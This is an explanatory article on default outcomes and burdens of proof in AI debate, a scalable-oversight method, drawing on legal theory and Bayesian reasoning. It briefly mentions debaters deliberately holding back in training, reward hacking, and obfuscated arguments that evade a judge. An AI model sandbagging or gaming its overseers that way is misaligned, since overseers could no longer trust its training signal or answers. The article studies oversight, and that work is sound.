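# Burden of proof and default outcomes in AI debate protocols

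## What an AI debate is, and why it needs a default outcome

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check on their own. Two AI systems argue, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems more capable than their supervisors. It is part of scalable oversight, a field that studies how to give such systems accurate feedback even when they know more than the person giving it.

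Real debates end before the debaters have settled every point. Some objections get no reply, others get a reply that doesn't help the judge decide, and the judge still has to give a verdict. So every debate protocol, meaning the rules that the debaters and the judge must follow, has a default outcome, which is the verdict that applies when the debate has not settled the matter. If the protocol's designers don't specify this verdict, the judge chooses it out of habit.

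### The game

In the 2018 game, both systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so neither system benefits from leaving the other's errors unchallenged.

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which is warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any of these statements might have felt quite sure and missed the next fact. The debate therefore ends when a debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels ready. A debater also loses by changing answers. If Alice switched from Alaska to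 Hawaii after Bob suggested Bali, Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

A debate like this can be short because it follows a single line through a potentially enormous tree of arguments and counterarguments. Irving and colleagues compare it to the board game Go. An amateur can't see why a professional's move is best, but can count the score once two professionals have played the game out. They also give a mathematical version in which the judge is a fast algorithm. With one system to help it, this judge can settle only questions whose answers come with a short, checkable proof (the class NP). With two opposed systems that play perfectly, it can settle everything in PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe is far larger. No point stays open in this version only because the algorithm outputs true or false for every finished transcript, and its output for an unclear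 transcript is the default outcome.

The verdict is mainly used as a training signal. Developers commonly train AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters who can't tell a true answer from a plausible one reward plausibility. In a debate, the reward goes to whichever system withstands criticism from an opponent that has an incentive to find fault. After training, the system can answer without a debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model this way on mathematics problems. The model writes a solution, the same model in another role criticises it, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six votes go to the solution, its writer gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

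People could also use a debate to check a particular piece of work. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent that has done a social science research project involving many small choices about data and method, and a second AI that looks for flaws in it. The most ambitious use is to support a claim that a whole system is safe. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline such an argument for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. They don't think anyone can make the argument convincingly yet. Among other things, it requires assurance that the debaters aren't holding back during training and that the human judgments reliably reward correct answers.

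When a debate is between two rival answers, an undecided judge can declare a tie. The mathematics and social-science debates are about a single answer. The claimant (usually Alice) proposes and defends it, and the objector (usually Bob) attacks it. An undecided judge must still accept or reject the answer, unless the protocol allows the judge to give no verdict.

### Why refuting a lie might be easier than sustaining one

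The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues present as a hypothesis to test. The intuition is that a lie has to be consistent with everything around it, while the objector needs to find only one inconsistency.

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a short public account of the proposal, describes a game in which two people see a photograph and a judge does not. Alice says, truthfully, that it shows a cat and that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who must argue that it shows a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the spot. Each player may also reveal one pixel to the judge during the game. If Alice misdescribes a pixel, Bob can reveal it and win, so if he never reveals one, he in effect admits that she is right. Even this simple game therefore has a default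 outcome, because silence counts against a player who had an easy and decisive test available. The paper reports that when staff played the game informally, the honest player tended to win.

In a more controlled test, the judge was a classifier that was given only six pixels from each image of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. Irving and colleagues then had an honest player and a liar each name a digit before taking turns choosing the pixels, and the honest player won 88.9% of the time. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest player won 74.4% of the time.

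Unlike pixels, sentences can be false. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates between language models about a short story that the judge couldn't read. Models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew as the models became more persuasive overall. This is better evidence for the 2018 claim, although the judge could rely on verified quotations from the story, which the debaters couldn't fake.

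### Consultancy: the same judge without an objector

Experimenters measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this comparison. The consultant's assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the consultant gets twice the space per turn so that the judge has as much to read per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, where one system talks to a person who can't verify what it says. With human experts, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, which used AI debaters and consultants, human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after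 consultancies. In tests with an AI judge, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the expert must so often argue for the wrong answer. They therefore also studied consultants who argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves. AI judges found these consultants about equally convincing whether they were right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, the judges rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the right ones. Debate did clearly better than a judge answering the question alone only when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see.

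The newest results with people point the same way. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they read an exchange. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but changed little with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied a lone AI adviser over several conversations. When participants never learned the correct answers, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time. Arguing for the truth helped only when participants were already confident. These results suggest that truth is not very persuasive by itself, and that any advantage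 it has in a debate comes from the objections. They don't refute the 2018 claim, which is about lies that meet an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is also in a consultancy.

### Why points stay open

Objections and replies both use up a debater's limited space. Khan and colleagues gave each debater three rounds of 150 words, and Carro and colleagues gave three turns of 100. Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters a turn and lowered the judge's score a little for every extra round, because debaters with unlimited time could have revealed the entire story. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 150 words. In early runs without a cap, the critic wrote at length and won almost every debate because the judge favored longer critiques. They concede that the cap also keeps critics from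 saying enough. A claimant who has 150 words to answer five objections will probably leave one unanswered.

Some debate formats give the claimant no chance to reply. In the simplest version that Kenton and colleagues trained, Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and the judge votes. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that cutting the rebuttals made no measurable difference to how well AI judges did, and they suggest using only an answer, a critique and a verdict because it takes less compute. Every objection in such a debate goes unanswered, so if a rule penalised the claimant for unanswered objections, Bob would win whenever he raised one.

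The judge's attention is also limited. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how many bits of a debate a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. For problems that debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a small constant number of bits. This reduces the judge's work, but it also means that the judge can leave most of a long transcript unread.

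Honest debaters also overlook important arguments or evidence, as they did in 46% of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues analysed. In 33%, the judge ended the debate too soon, either after a single round or straight after a change of mind, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's final reasoning. Some flaws are impossible for any debater to find. An obfuscated argument, for example, makes a false case through so many plausible steps that neither side can locate the bad one.

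Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. For example, if the limit is 100 moves, Alice can claim that the question won't be resolved within 100, and Bob can refute her by resolving it. It is hard to decide how strong the argument for ignorance must be, since debate becomes useless if "nobody can know" always wins.

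### The states of a point

When the debate stops, a point can be in any of these states:

- Never challenged. Alice asserted it and Bob let it pass. This can be deliberate: in the social-science example of Li and colleagues, Alice's claim rests on a whole set of published papers, and Bob checks one that he draws at random.
- Unanswered. Bob objected and Alice made no reply, whether by choice, by oversight or for want of a turn.
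- Contested. Alice replied, and the judge can't tell which of them is right.
- Substantiated. Bob's objection comes with evidence that the judge can check, such as an input on which a program fails.
- Conceded. One side accepts what the other says. Resignation in the 2018 game is a concession, and in the debates of Elasky and colleagues the critic may agree with the answer from the outset. Carro and colleagues told debaters to keep to their assigned line throughout, so that the two wouldn't drift into agreement.

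The states can overlap because "substantiated" describes Bob's evidence, while "unanswered" and "contested" describe what happened to the objection afterwards. For example, an objection can be both substantiated and unanswered.

### A worked example: the median program

Alice claims that her program returns the median of any valid list of numbers. (The median is the middle value of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even number of them.) Bob makes two objections. He says that the program crashes on an empty list, and he supplies that list as a test input. He also says that the program loses precision on very large numbers, but gives no example. Alice replies that the specification excludes empty lists. She doesn't respond to the objection about precision, and the debate ends.

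Suppose the program is too long for the judge to read, but the judge can run it on Bob's input and look at the specification. The judge finds that the program does crash, but that the specification excludes empty lists, so the crash is irrelevant to a claim about valid ones. Only the precision objection remains, which Bob hasn't substantiated and Alice hasn't answered.

Under one possible rule, the claim stands unless some objection is both substantiated and unrefuted. Alice wins under this rule because she refuted the empty-list objection, which Bob had substantiated, and he never substantiated the one about precision.

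Another rule is that the claim fails if any objection goes unanswered. Under this rule, Bob wins on the objection for which he offered no evidence. Competitive debating between people is somewhat similar, because debaters lose credit for every argument they fail to address. Irving and colleagues deliberately chose the opposite for their game, in which a debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent made. Taken literally, that would give Alice the win for refuting the empty-list objection, whether or not the objection about large numbers is correct. Irving and colleagues warn that judges may find this unintuitive and keep believing the point that nobody refuted.

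Alternatively, the judge may weigh everything, in which case the verdict depends on who is judging. A judge who programs might know that common number formats round off large values, and take Bob's hint seriously. Another might notice that Bob supplied an input for only one of his two objections, and conclude that he has none for the other. A third might just feel that Alice dodged the question. One instruction that Irving and colleagues suggest for the judge, to pick whoever said the most useful true thing, is a rule of this sort.

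Whether Bob was right about precision depends on code that the judge hasn't read. If the program averages the two middle values in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, a list containing 9,007,199,254,740,993 twice gets a median of 9,007,199,254,740,992, and his objection is correct. If the program uses exact arithmetic, his objection is false. The transcript is the same in both cases. If the program rounds, the rule requiring evidence from Bob lets a false claim pass. This doesn't count against the rule's soundness, the property that an honest objector can make a false claim lose, because Bob could have won by giving that list. Soundness would fail if the flaw were real and Bob had no way to find an input that shows it. If the program is exact, the rule penalizing silence rejects a true claim. Completeness, the property that an honest claimant with a true claim can win, holds only if Alice has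 room to answer everything Bob might raise, and Bob can raise an objection without an example in about ten words.

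## Burden of proof, standard of proof and presumption

The three rules for the median program differ in who loses the point about precision, which neither debater settled. Courts face the same problem when nobody has proved a fact, and they resolve it with several rules that lawyers call the burden of proof. Some of these rules determine who has to bring evidence and others determine who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, so the designers of a debate protocol can choose them separately.

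### Why a court can't leave a case undecided

A judge in court may not answer *non liquet* ("it is not clear"). Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, describe a legal obligation to deliver a judgment even where the law has a gap. When the evidence is insufficient or contradictory, the judge applies rules, many of them unwritten, about which party bears the consequences of an unproven fact. Usually each party has to prove its own claims, with exceptions for weaker parties such as consumers. Courts can also take into account how hard it is to prove that something didn't happen.

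Refusing to decide would still favour one side. If a lender sues for repayment and the court declines to rule, the borrower keeps the money. Walton and Macagno's *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) analyses at length an example from outside the courts by the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B wants M not to. M will invest only if convinced that the property is profitable. If M stays in doubt, M doesn't invest, and B wins even without making an argument. Wigmore called A's risk of losing this way the "risk of nonpersuasion".

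Debates about a single answer are similar. A protocol can let the judge abstain, but somebody must then decide whether to run Alice's program, and that person needs a rule for such cases.

These rules also depend on the judge noticing when it is in doubt. Linna and Linna point out that language models are often overconfident. An AI judge might therefore decide a point on weak evidence when it should have treated it as unproven and applied the default outcome.

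### The burdens of production and persuasion

Prakken and Sartor (2018), in *Burdens of proof and presumptions*, define each burden by who loses. The burden of production on a point falls on whoever loses that point if nobody provides any evidence about it. The burden of persuasion falls on whoever loses the point in the end if the evidence is balanced.

A party needs little evidence to meet the burden of production. *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, an earlier and longer treatment by Prakken and Sartor, collects descriptions of how much is required, such as a "scintilla" of evidence, or enough for reasonable people to disagree. If a party brings less than that, the judge rules against it on the point, and in a jury trial the jury never considers the matter. Once the party has brought enough, the burden of production has no further effect. The burden of persuasion matters only after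 all the evidence is in. The party that bears it must convince whoever decides the facts, while the opponent only has to leave enough doubt to prevent that.

The two burdens can fall on different parties. In a murder trial, the prosecution must produce evidence of a killing and of intent, but it can't be expected to anticipate every defence, so an accused who claims self-defence must produce some evidence of it. Once she has, the prosecution must persuade the court that she did not act in self-defence. In a civil dispute about a contract, both burdens on each issue fall on the same party. The plaintiff bears them for the offer and its acceptance, and a defendant who says she was insane when she accepted bears them for her insanity. If the evidence about her insanity is evenly balanced, the contract stands.

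Prakken and Sartor think people are confusing the burden of production with what lawyers call the tactical burden when they say, as they often do, that the burden of proof "shifts" after one side makes a good point. A side has the tactical burden when it needs to bring more evidence because it would probably lose if the proceedings stopped now. No law assigns this burden, and it can change sides any number of times, while the burdens of production and persuasion stay where the law puts them.

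Suppose a debate protocol copied the murder trial. Bob would have the burden of production for each flaw he alleges, and Alice would have the burden of persuading the judge that her program is correct. On the crash, Bob's empty list meets his burden of production, and Alice's appeal to the specification meets her burden of persuasion. Bob's remark about precision doesn't meet his burden, so Alice loses nothing by ignoring it. If the protocol didn't give Bob a burden of production, Alice would have to answer that remark by persuading the judge that her program is precise.

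A protocol could also copy a rule that counts silence against a party. In Dutch and Italian civil procedure, the judge must accept a factual statement that the other party doesn't contest, even if there is no evidence for it. Prakken and Sartor call this a burden of contesting. If Alice had such a burden for Bob's objections, Bob would win the point about precision, whether or not her silence was good evidence that he was right.

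Who bears the burden of persuasion also depends on what the debate is about. Walton and Macagno distinguish a dispute, in which each side has its own thesis to prove, from a dissent, in which one side has a thesis and the other only tries to cast doubt on it. The debate over Alaska and Bali is a dispute, and both answers can fail. The debate about the median program is a dissent, because Bob doesn't have to offer a better program.

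### The standard of proof

The standard of proof is how probable a claim must be before the judge accepts it. Most civil cases require the claim to be more probable than not, while criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The same events can therefore lead to different verdicts, as when O.J. Simpson was acquitted of murder but the victims' families later won a civil suit against him. Legal probabilists, who interpret these standards as numbers, put the civil standard at anything above 0.5 and the criminal one at perhaps 0.95.

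A threshold of this kind follows from the costs of the two possible errors. The derivation below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, with claims in place of defendants. Let p be the probability that Alice's claim is true, given everything the judge has seen. Let c_FA be the cost of accepting a false claim (a false acceptance) and c_FR the cost of rejecting a true one (a false rejection).

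- If the judge accepts, the claim is false with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FA.
- If the judge rejects, the claim is true with probability p, so the expected cost is p × c_FR.

Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FA < p × c_FR. Adding p × c_FA to both sides gives c_FA < p × (c_FA + c_FR), so the judge should accept when

p > c_FA / (c_FA + c_FR).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold is 0.9. Suppose the judge then thinks Alice's program is 80% likely to be correct. If a false rejection counts as a loss of 1, accepting the program has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and rejecting it has an expected loss of 0.8. The judge should therefore reject the program, even though the judge thinks it is probably correct.

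The right standard of proof depends only on how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other. Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that high stakes alone don't justify a strict standard, because they can make mistakes in both directions worse. He compares choosing a legal standard to making a medical decision such as whether to operate, which depends on what the surgery does to the healthy and what the illness does to the sick. Nobody would decide on surgery by a general 50% rule, or by the maxim that ten sick people should go untreated rather than one healthy person have an operation.

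With a threshold of 0.9, the ratio of false rejections to false acceptances depends on how probable the claims are, so it won't necessarily be nine to one. If 100 claims each have a probability of 0.95, the judge accepts them all and should expect five false acceptances and no false rejections. If they each have a probability of 0.8, the judge rejects them all and should expect 80 false rejections and no false acceptances. The judge would have to use a threshold of 0.5 to make the fewest errors overall. This all assumes that the judge's probabilities are accurate.

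Kaplow's deeper criticism is that the usual reasoning about thresholds takes the cases as given. People know that courts will judge them, so the standard of proof affects how many of them do harm and how many avoid harmless activities for fear of a mistaken verdict. He argues that in plausible settings a stricter standard can even increase the number of false convictions. This matters for AI debate because the verdict is usually a reward, which influences what the debaters say next time. The formula gives the right threshold for deciding whether to use one particular answer, but that threshold may not give the best training signal.

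The standard of proof sets how convinced the judge must be, and the burden of persuasion determines which debater must convince the judge. Suppose the standard is 0.9. If Alice bears the burden, the judge accepts her claim only when its probability is above 0.9. If Bob bears it, he must show with a probability above 0.9 that the claim is false, so the judge accepts the claim whenever its probability is at least 0.1. A judge who puts the probability at 0.7 would reject the claim if Alice bears the burden and accept it if Bob does. The allocation matters much more under a strict standard like this than under the 0.5 standard of civil cases, where it changes the outcome only when the judge puts the probability at exactly 0.5.

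### Presumptions and prior probabilities

A prior probability is how likely the judge thinks a claim is before seeing the evidence in the debate. If 70 of Alice's last 100 programs were correct and the judge knows nothing else about the new one, 0.7 is a reasonable prior.

A presumption is a rule that lets the judge accept something as true without the proof otherwise required. Walton (2014), in *Introduction to Basic Concepts and Methods*, defines it for the law of evidence as a device for taking a proposition into account even though the argument for it is too weak to meet the burden of proof. Prakken and Sartor describe the usual form of such a rule, in which, once a party proves certain facts, the court may also accept certain others unless someone brings evidence against them.

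Presumptions and priors can point in opposite directions. In *Burden of Proof*, Walton (1988) imagines that Larry picks up a gun and has no information about whether it is loaded. It makes sense for Larry to presume that it is. Even if he thinks the gun is probably empty, he can still be right to handle it as loaded, because treating a loaded gun as empty could kill someone. By the formula, if that mistake is 999 times as bad as treating an empty gun as loaded, he should act as if the gun is empty only when he is more than 99.9% sure that it is.

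Some presumptions depend on how often the presumed fact is true. Others, as Prakken and Sartor note, exist for reasons of fairness, for example because one party has better access to the information. You can't tell from a presumption alone how likely it is to be true. A protocol might presume Alice's answer correct until Bob shows a flaw because her answers are usually right, or because flaws are easy for Bob to demonstrate. If Bob is absent, the presumption is evidence about her answer only in the first case.

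### Arguments that are in, out or undecided

In a debate, objections meet replies, and the replies meet further objections. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced a simple model of this in 1995, called an argumentation framework. It consists of a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. What the arguments say plays no role in the model. In the version that Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, use, every argument gets one of three labels:

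- It is in (accepted) if all the arguments that attack it are out.
- It is out (rejected) if at least one argument that attacks it is in.
- Otherwise it is undecided.

When more than one labelling satisfies these conditions, Calegari and Sartor choose the grounded labelling, which accepts the fewest arguments.

Suppose Bob objects to Alice's claim and nobody attacks his objection. An argument is in if all its attackers are out, so the objection is in because it has no attackers. Alice's claim is out because it has an attacker that is in.

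Now suppose that Alice attacks the objection and Bob has no answer. Her reply is in, so the objection is out. The objection was the claim's only attacker, so the claim is in again. This is called reinstatement. Prakken and Sartor illustrate it with Dutch law, under which adults can make contracts. Someone argues that a person can make a contract because he or she is an adult. An opponent replies that the person is under 18 and so is a minor. But the person is married, and under the rule Prakken and Sartor cite, married people under 18 aren't minors. This third argument defeats the objection, so the original argument succeeds.

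Finally, two arguments may attack each other, such as the statements of two witnesses who contradict each other and seem equally reliable. The conditions allow either one to be in and the other out, or both to be undecided. The grounded labelling accepts as little as possible, so both are undecided. Anything that depends on the conflict is undecided too. For example, if Bob's objection and Alice's reply attack each other, the objection is undecided, and so is the claim it attacks.

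Judges can often say which of two conflicting arguments is better, and the model can then let only the better argument attack the other. Prakken and Sartor use this step to represent the standard of proof. Under the civil standard, a slightly stronger argument defeats its rival outright. Under the criminal standard, it does so only if it is so much stronger that the judge would certainly accept its conclusion. Otherwise, the two arguments defeat each other. A stricter standard therefore leaves more points undecided, and the burden of persuasion settles more of them.

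In this model, an argument with no evidence behind it can defeat a claim. If Bob's remark about precision counts as an argument, it defeats Alice's claim, just as it would under the rule that any unanswered objection defeats a claim. The burden of production can prevent this by keeping the remark out of the framework until Bob supports it. Walton and Macagno describe an earlier computer model of legal argument, by Farley and Freeman, in which the burden of proof filters moves, and a side that can find no support for a claim immediately loses the argument.

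### How a burden turns undecided into out

Calegari and Sartor add a second stage to the labelling. Arguments labelled in or out keep their labels, and the burden of persuasion changes only the labels of undecided arguments.

Their main example is a malpractice case. A doctor is liable for harm to a patient unless she shows that she wasn't negligent, and following the medical guidelines counts as not being negligent. Nobody disputes that the patient was harmed, but it's uncertain whether the doctor followed the guidelines. The patient argues that the doctor didn't follow them, so she was negligent. The doctor argues that she did, so she wasn't negligent and isn't liable. Her argument against liability relies on an exception to the rule that harm leads to liability, so it takes priority over the patient's argument from harm.

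Without a burden of persuasion, the two arguments about the guidelines attack each other and are both undecided. The arguments about negligence are undecided too. So is the argument that the doctor is liable, because the exception she raises against it is undecided. Only the argument that the patient suffered harm is in, but a court still has to decide whether the doctor is liable.

Under Italian law, the doctor has the burden of persuasion for the claim that she was not negligent. In the second stage, an undecided argument for a conclusion that carries this burden is out if it doesn't outrank every surviving opposing argument, or if any step it rests on is still in doubt. The doctor's argument that she wasn't negligent meets both conditions, so it is out and the patient's argument that she was negligent is in. The doctor's exception depended on her not having been negligent, so it is also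 out. No surviving argument now opposes the argument from harm to liability, and the doctor loses the case.

The court still doesn't know whether she followed the guidelines, and the basic version of the model leaves that question undecided. Calegari and Sartor also define an extended version that carries the result back to the earlier steps, so the court must accept that she didn't follow the guidelines. The basic version seems the better guide for AI debate, because a judge who rejects Alice's claim on the burden of persuasion has not shown that it is false. Anyone who reused the verdict as evidence about her program would be relying on a claim nobody had established.

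In another of their examples, a woman has shot and killed a robber in her house, and the evidence conflicts on whether he was threatening her with a gun. The prosecution has the burden of persuasion that she didn't act in self-defence. Its argument for this is labelled out, so the court acquits her. The evidence is as inconclusive as in the malpractice case, but here the accused benefits from the doubt.

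A party can also have the burden of proof for the whole case while the opponent has it for one issue. Calegari and Sartor rerun the malpractice example with a burden on the patient to establish liability, while the doctor still has to show that she wasn't negligent. Their model resolves the negligence issue first. The doctor fails to meet her burden, and the patient then meets his.

In the median program example, suppose Alice had answered Bob's objection by saying that her program uses exact arithmetic. Bob insists that it doesn't, and the judge can't read the code, so the grounded labelling leaves her claim undecided. If Alice has the burden of persuasion on precision, her reply is labelled out, Bob's objection is labelled in, and her claim fails. If Bob has the burden, his objection is labelled out and her claim stands.

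The model does not settle every case. Calegari and Sartor give the example of an argument that leads through an intermediate step to the denial of its own starting point. If there is a burden on that starting point, the conclusion stays undecided and there is no complete labelling. They call their work preliminary and leave the different standards of proof to future extensions.

### Does a burden add anything to a prior and a threshold?

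A legal probabilist might object that these distinctions reduce to two numbers, a prior and a threshold. The judge updates the prior on the evidence and compares the result with the threshold. Moving the burden of persuasion from Alice to Bob under a standard of 0.9 just changes the threshold from 0.9 to 0.1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy even treats "burden of persuasion" as another name for the standard of proof.

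The objection seems right for a verdict on a single point. It also applies to the tactical burden, since debaters who know the prior, the evidence so far and the threshold can work out who is losing. Prakken and Sartor accept that their analysis of both burdens carries over to methods that use probabilities.

A single threshold works less well when a claim has several parts. Suppose a judge thinks it 80% likely that the defendant accepted the contract and 45% likely that she was insane when she did, and that these are independent. The probability of a binding contract is then 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44, so a threshold of 0.5 for the whole claim would favour the defendant. But if each side must prove its own points, the plaintiff wins, because he has proved acceptance and the defendant hasn't proved insanity. This is arguably a flaw in the law, since the judge upholds a contract that probably isn't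 binding. Either way, the allocation of burdens changes the verdict, and no single threshold for the whole claim could reproduce its effect in all cases.

The better reply is that a burden of production tells the parties who must bring evidence, which they need to know before the judge has anything to weigh. Suppose that 15% of intentional killings were in self-defence and that a conviction requires a probability of 0.9. If the prosecution proved an intentional killing and nobody mentioned self-defence, the probability of murder would be 0.85, and the court would have to acquit in every such case. Under a burden of production, the court avoids this by ignoring self-defence until the accused brings some evidence of it. A probabilist can answer that an accused person with such evidence would have brought it, so its absence makes self-defence less likely. But that inference is much stronger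 if she knew she had to bring it.

Walton's case of a lost dress shows the practical effect of the burden of proof. A customer claimed compensation from a dry cleaner for a dress she said she had left there. She had lost the receipt, and the cleaner's books had no record of the dress. The judge ruled for the cleaner because the customer had the burden of proving that she had left it there. She couldn't demand that the cleaner prove she hadn't. This rule gives customers who know it a reason to keep their receipts, so judges have better evidence in later cases.

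Bob is in much the same position with the median program. If he knows a bare remark about precision will count, he has no reason to look for an example, but if he knows it won't, he must find a list on which the program fails or drop the point. The judge may have the same prior and threshold in both debates, but Bob has to give the judge something to run only in the second.

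## What a judge can infer from silence

When the debate about the median program ends, Alice hasn't replied to Bob's remark about precision. If the protocol's rules require a reply, her silence can count against her for that reason alone, as uncontested statements do in Dutch and Italian courts. A judge can also treat her silence as evidence that Bob is right, but this is reasonable only if claimants with a good answer usually give it.

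Logicians are wary of arguments from ignorance, which conclude that something is true because nobody has shown it to be false. In *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, Walton and Macagno discuss a complaint by the critic Gaskins that skilful advocates now rely on the argument "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". Bob would be arguing this way if he claimed to have won on precision just because Alice said nothing. His argument is stronger if Alice would be expected to object if he were wrong.

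### Why Alice might not reply

The case for counting an unanswered objection against the claimant goes as follows:

1. If the objection had a good answer, Alice would be able to give it.
2. She had room to give it.
3. She wanted to win.
4. She gave no answer.
5. So the objection probably has no good answer.

Whether Alice could answer depends on the objection. If her program uses exact arithmetic, she can say so in one sentence, and since she wrote the program she should know. But suppose Bob had said that the program might fail on some list that nobody has tried. To answer that, Alice would have to show that the program works on every valid list. That may be very hard, so we would expect her to stay silent even if the program is correct. An AI system may also reach a right answer without being able to explain it, and some disputed steps are too hard for either debater to check.

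A debater who gets a turn may still not have room to answer every objection. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025), a survey of economic theory about evidence, gives the example of a pianist who can play both classical music and blues but has time for only one piece. Whichever she plays, she can't prove that she can play both. Listeners who hear a sonata would be wrong to conclude that she can't play blues. Similarly, if Alice has space for only one reply and uses it to deal with the empty list, a judge would be wrong to conclude that she has no answer about precision.

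The zero-sum reward is supposed to make Alice try to win, though a model might deliberately hold back. Even if she is trying to win, she has no reason to answer an objection that she expects the judge to ignore, and she'll use the words to strengthen another point instead. So what her silence means depends partly on the rule and on whether she knows it.

The argument also depends on an unlisted assumption, that Alice is less likely to reply when Bob is right. In a debate in ordinary language, she can always write something. If she replies confidently to every objection, good or bad, then she is silent only when she runs out of space, and the judge learns nothing from her silence.

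### Putting numbers on it

Bayes' rule shows how much each of these conditions matters. All the figures here are made up for illustration. Suppose that 30% of Bob's objections are correct, and that Alice answers 90% of the incorrect ones and 20% of the correct ones. Out of 100 objections:

- 30 are correct, and Alice leaves 80% of them unanswered, which is 24.
- 70 are incorrect, and she leaves 10% of them unanswered, which is 7.

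Of the 31 unanswered objections, 24 are correct, so the probability that an unanswered objection is correct is 24/31, or 0.77. Alice's silence raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.77 because she is eight times as likely to leave a correct objection unanswered as an incorrect one.

Suppose a word limit halves both of Alice's answering rates, to 45% and 10%. She then leaves 27 correct and 38.5 incorrect objections unanswered. The probability that an unanswered objection is correct falls to 27/65.5, or 0.41, even though the quality of the objections and Alice's honesty haven't changed.

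| Situation | Objections that are correct | Incorrect ones Alice answers | Correct ones Alice answers | Chance that an unanswered objection is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of room | 30% | 90% | 20% | 0.77 |
| Half the room | 30% | 45% | 10% | 0.41 |
| Alice replies to good and bad objections alike | 30% | 90% | 90% | 0.30 |
| Bob raises mostly bad objections | 5% | 90% | 20% | 0.30 |

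If the claim is true exactly when the objection is wrong, the claim is 23% likely to be true in the first situation and 59% likely in the second. A judge with an acceptance threshold of 50% should therefore reject the claim in the first situation and accept it in the second. A rule that treats every unanswered objection alike will give the wrong verdict in one of the two situations.

Developers could estimate Alice's answering rates by running debates on problems whose answers they know. But debate is meant for problems whose answers they don't know, and her rates might be quite different there.

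The same calculation applies when Bob is silent. Suppose 30% of Alice's claims are false, and Bob reports a flaw in 80% of the false claims and alleges one in 10% of the true ones. Out of 100 claims, he says nothing about 6 false ones and 63 true ones. His silence lowers the probability that a claim is false from 0.30 to 6/69, or about 0.09. But if flaws are so hard to find that he reports them in only 10% of the false claims, he says nothing about 27 false claims and 63 true ones. The probability is then 27/90, the same 0.30 the judge started with. A protocol that accepts every claim Bob doesn't challenge relies on his ability to find flaws, which the judge can't determine from the transcript.

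### Parties who can prove what they say

Economists have studied silence mostly in games where people can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Under some conditions, nobody can gain by staying silent in these games, a basic result that Ben-Porath and colleagues trace to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. Suppose Alice has run her program on ten tests and can show the judge the results. The judge wants to estimate how many tests the program passed, and Alice wants that estimate to be as high as possible.

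If Alice's program passed all ten tests, she'll show the results, because staying silent can't get her a higher estimate. So if she is silent, the judge knows that her program passed nine at most. If it passed nine, she'll show the results too, since otherwise the judge would group her with those whose programs passed fewer. The same reasoning applies to eight, and so on down to zero, in a process economists call unravelling. The judge ends up correctly assuming the worst about anyone who is silent.

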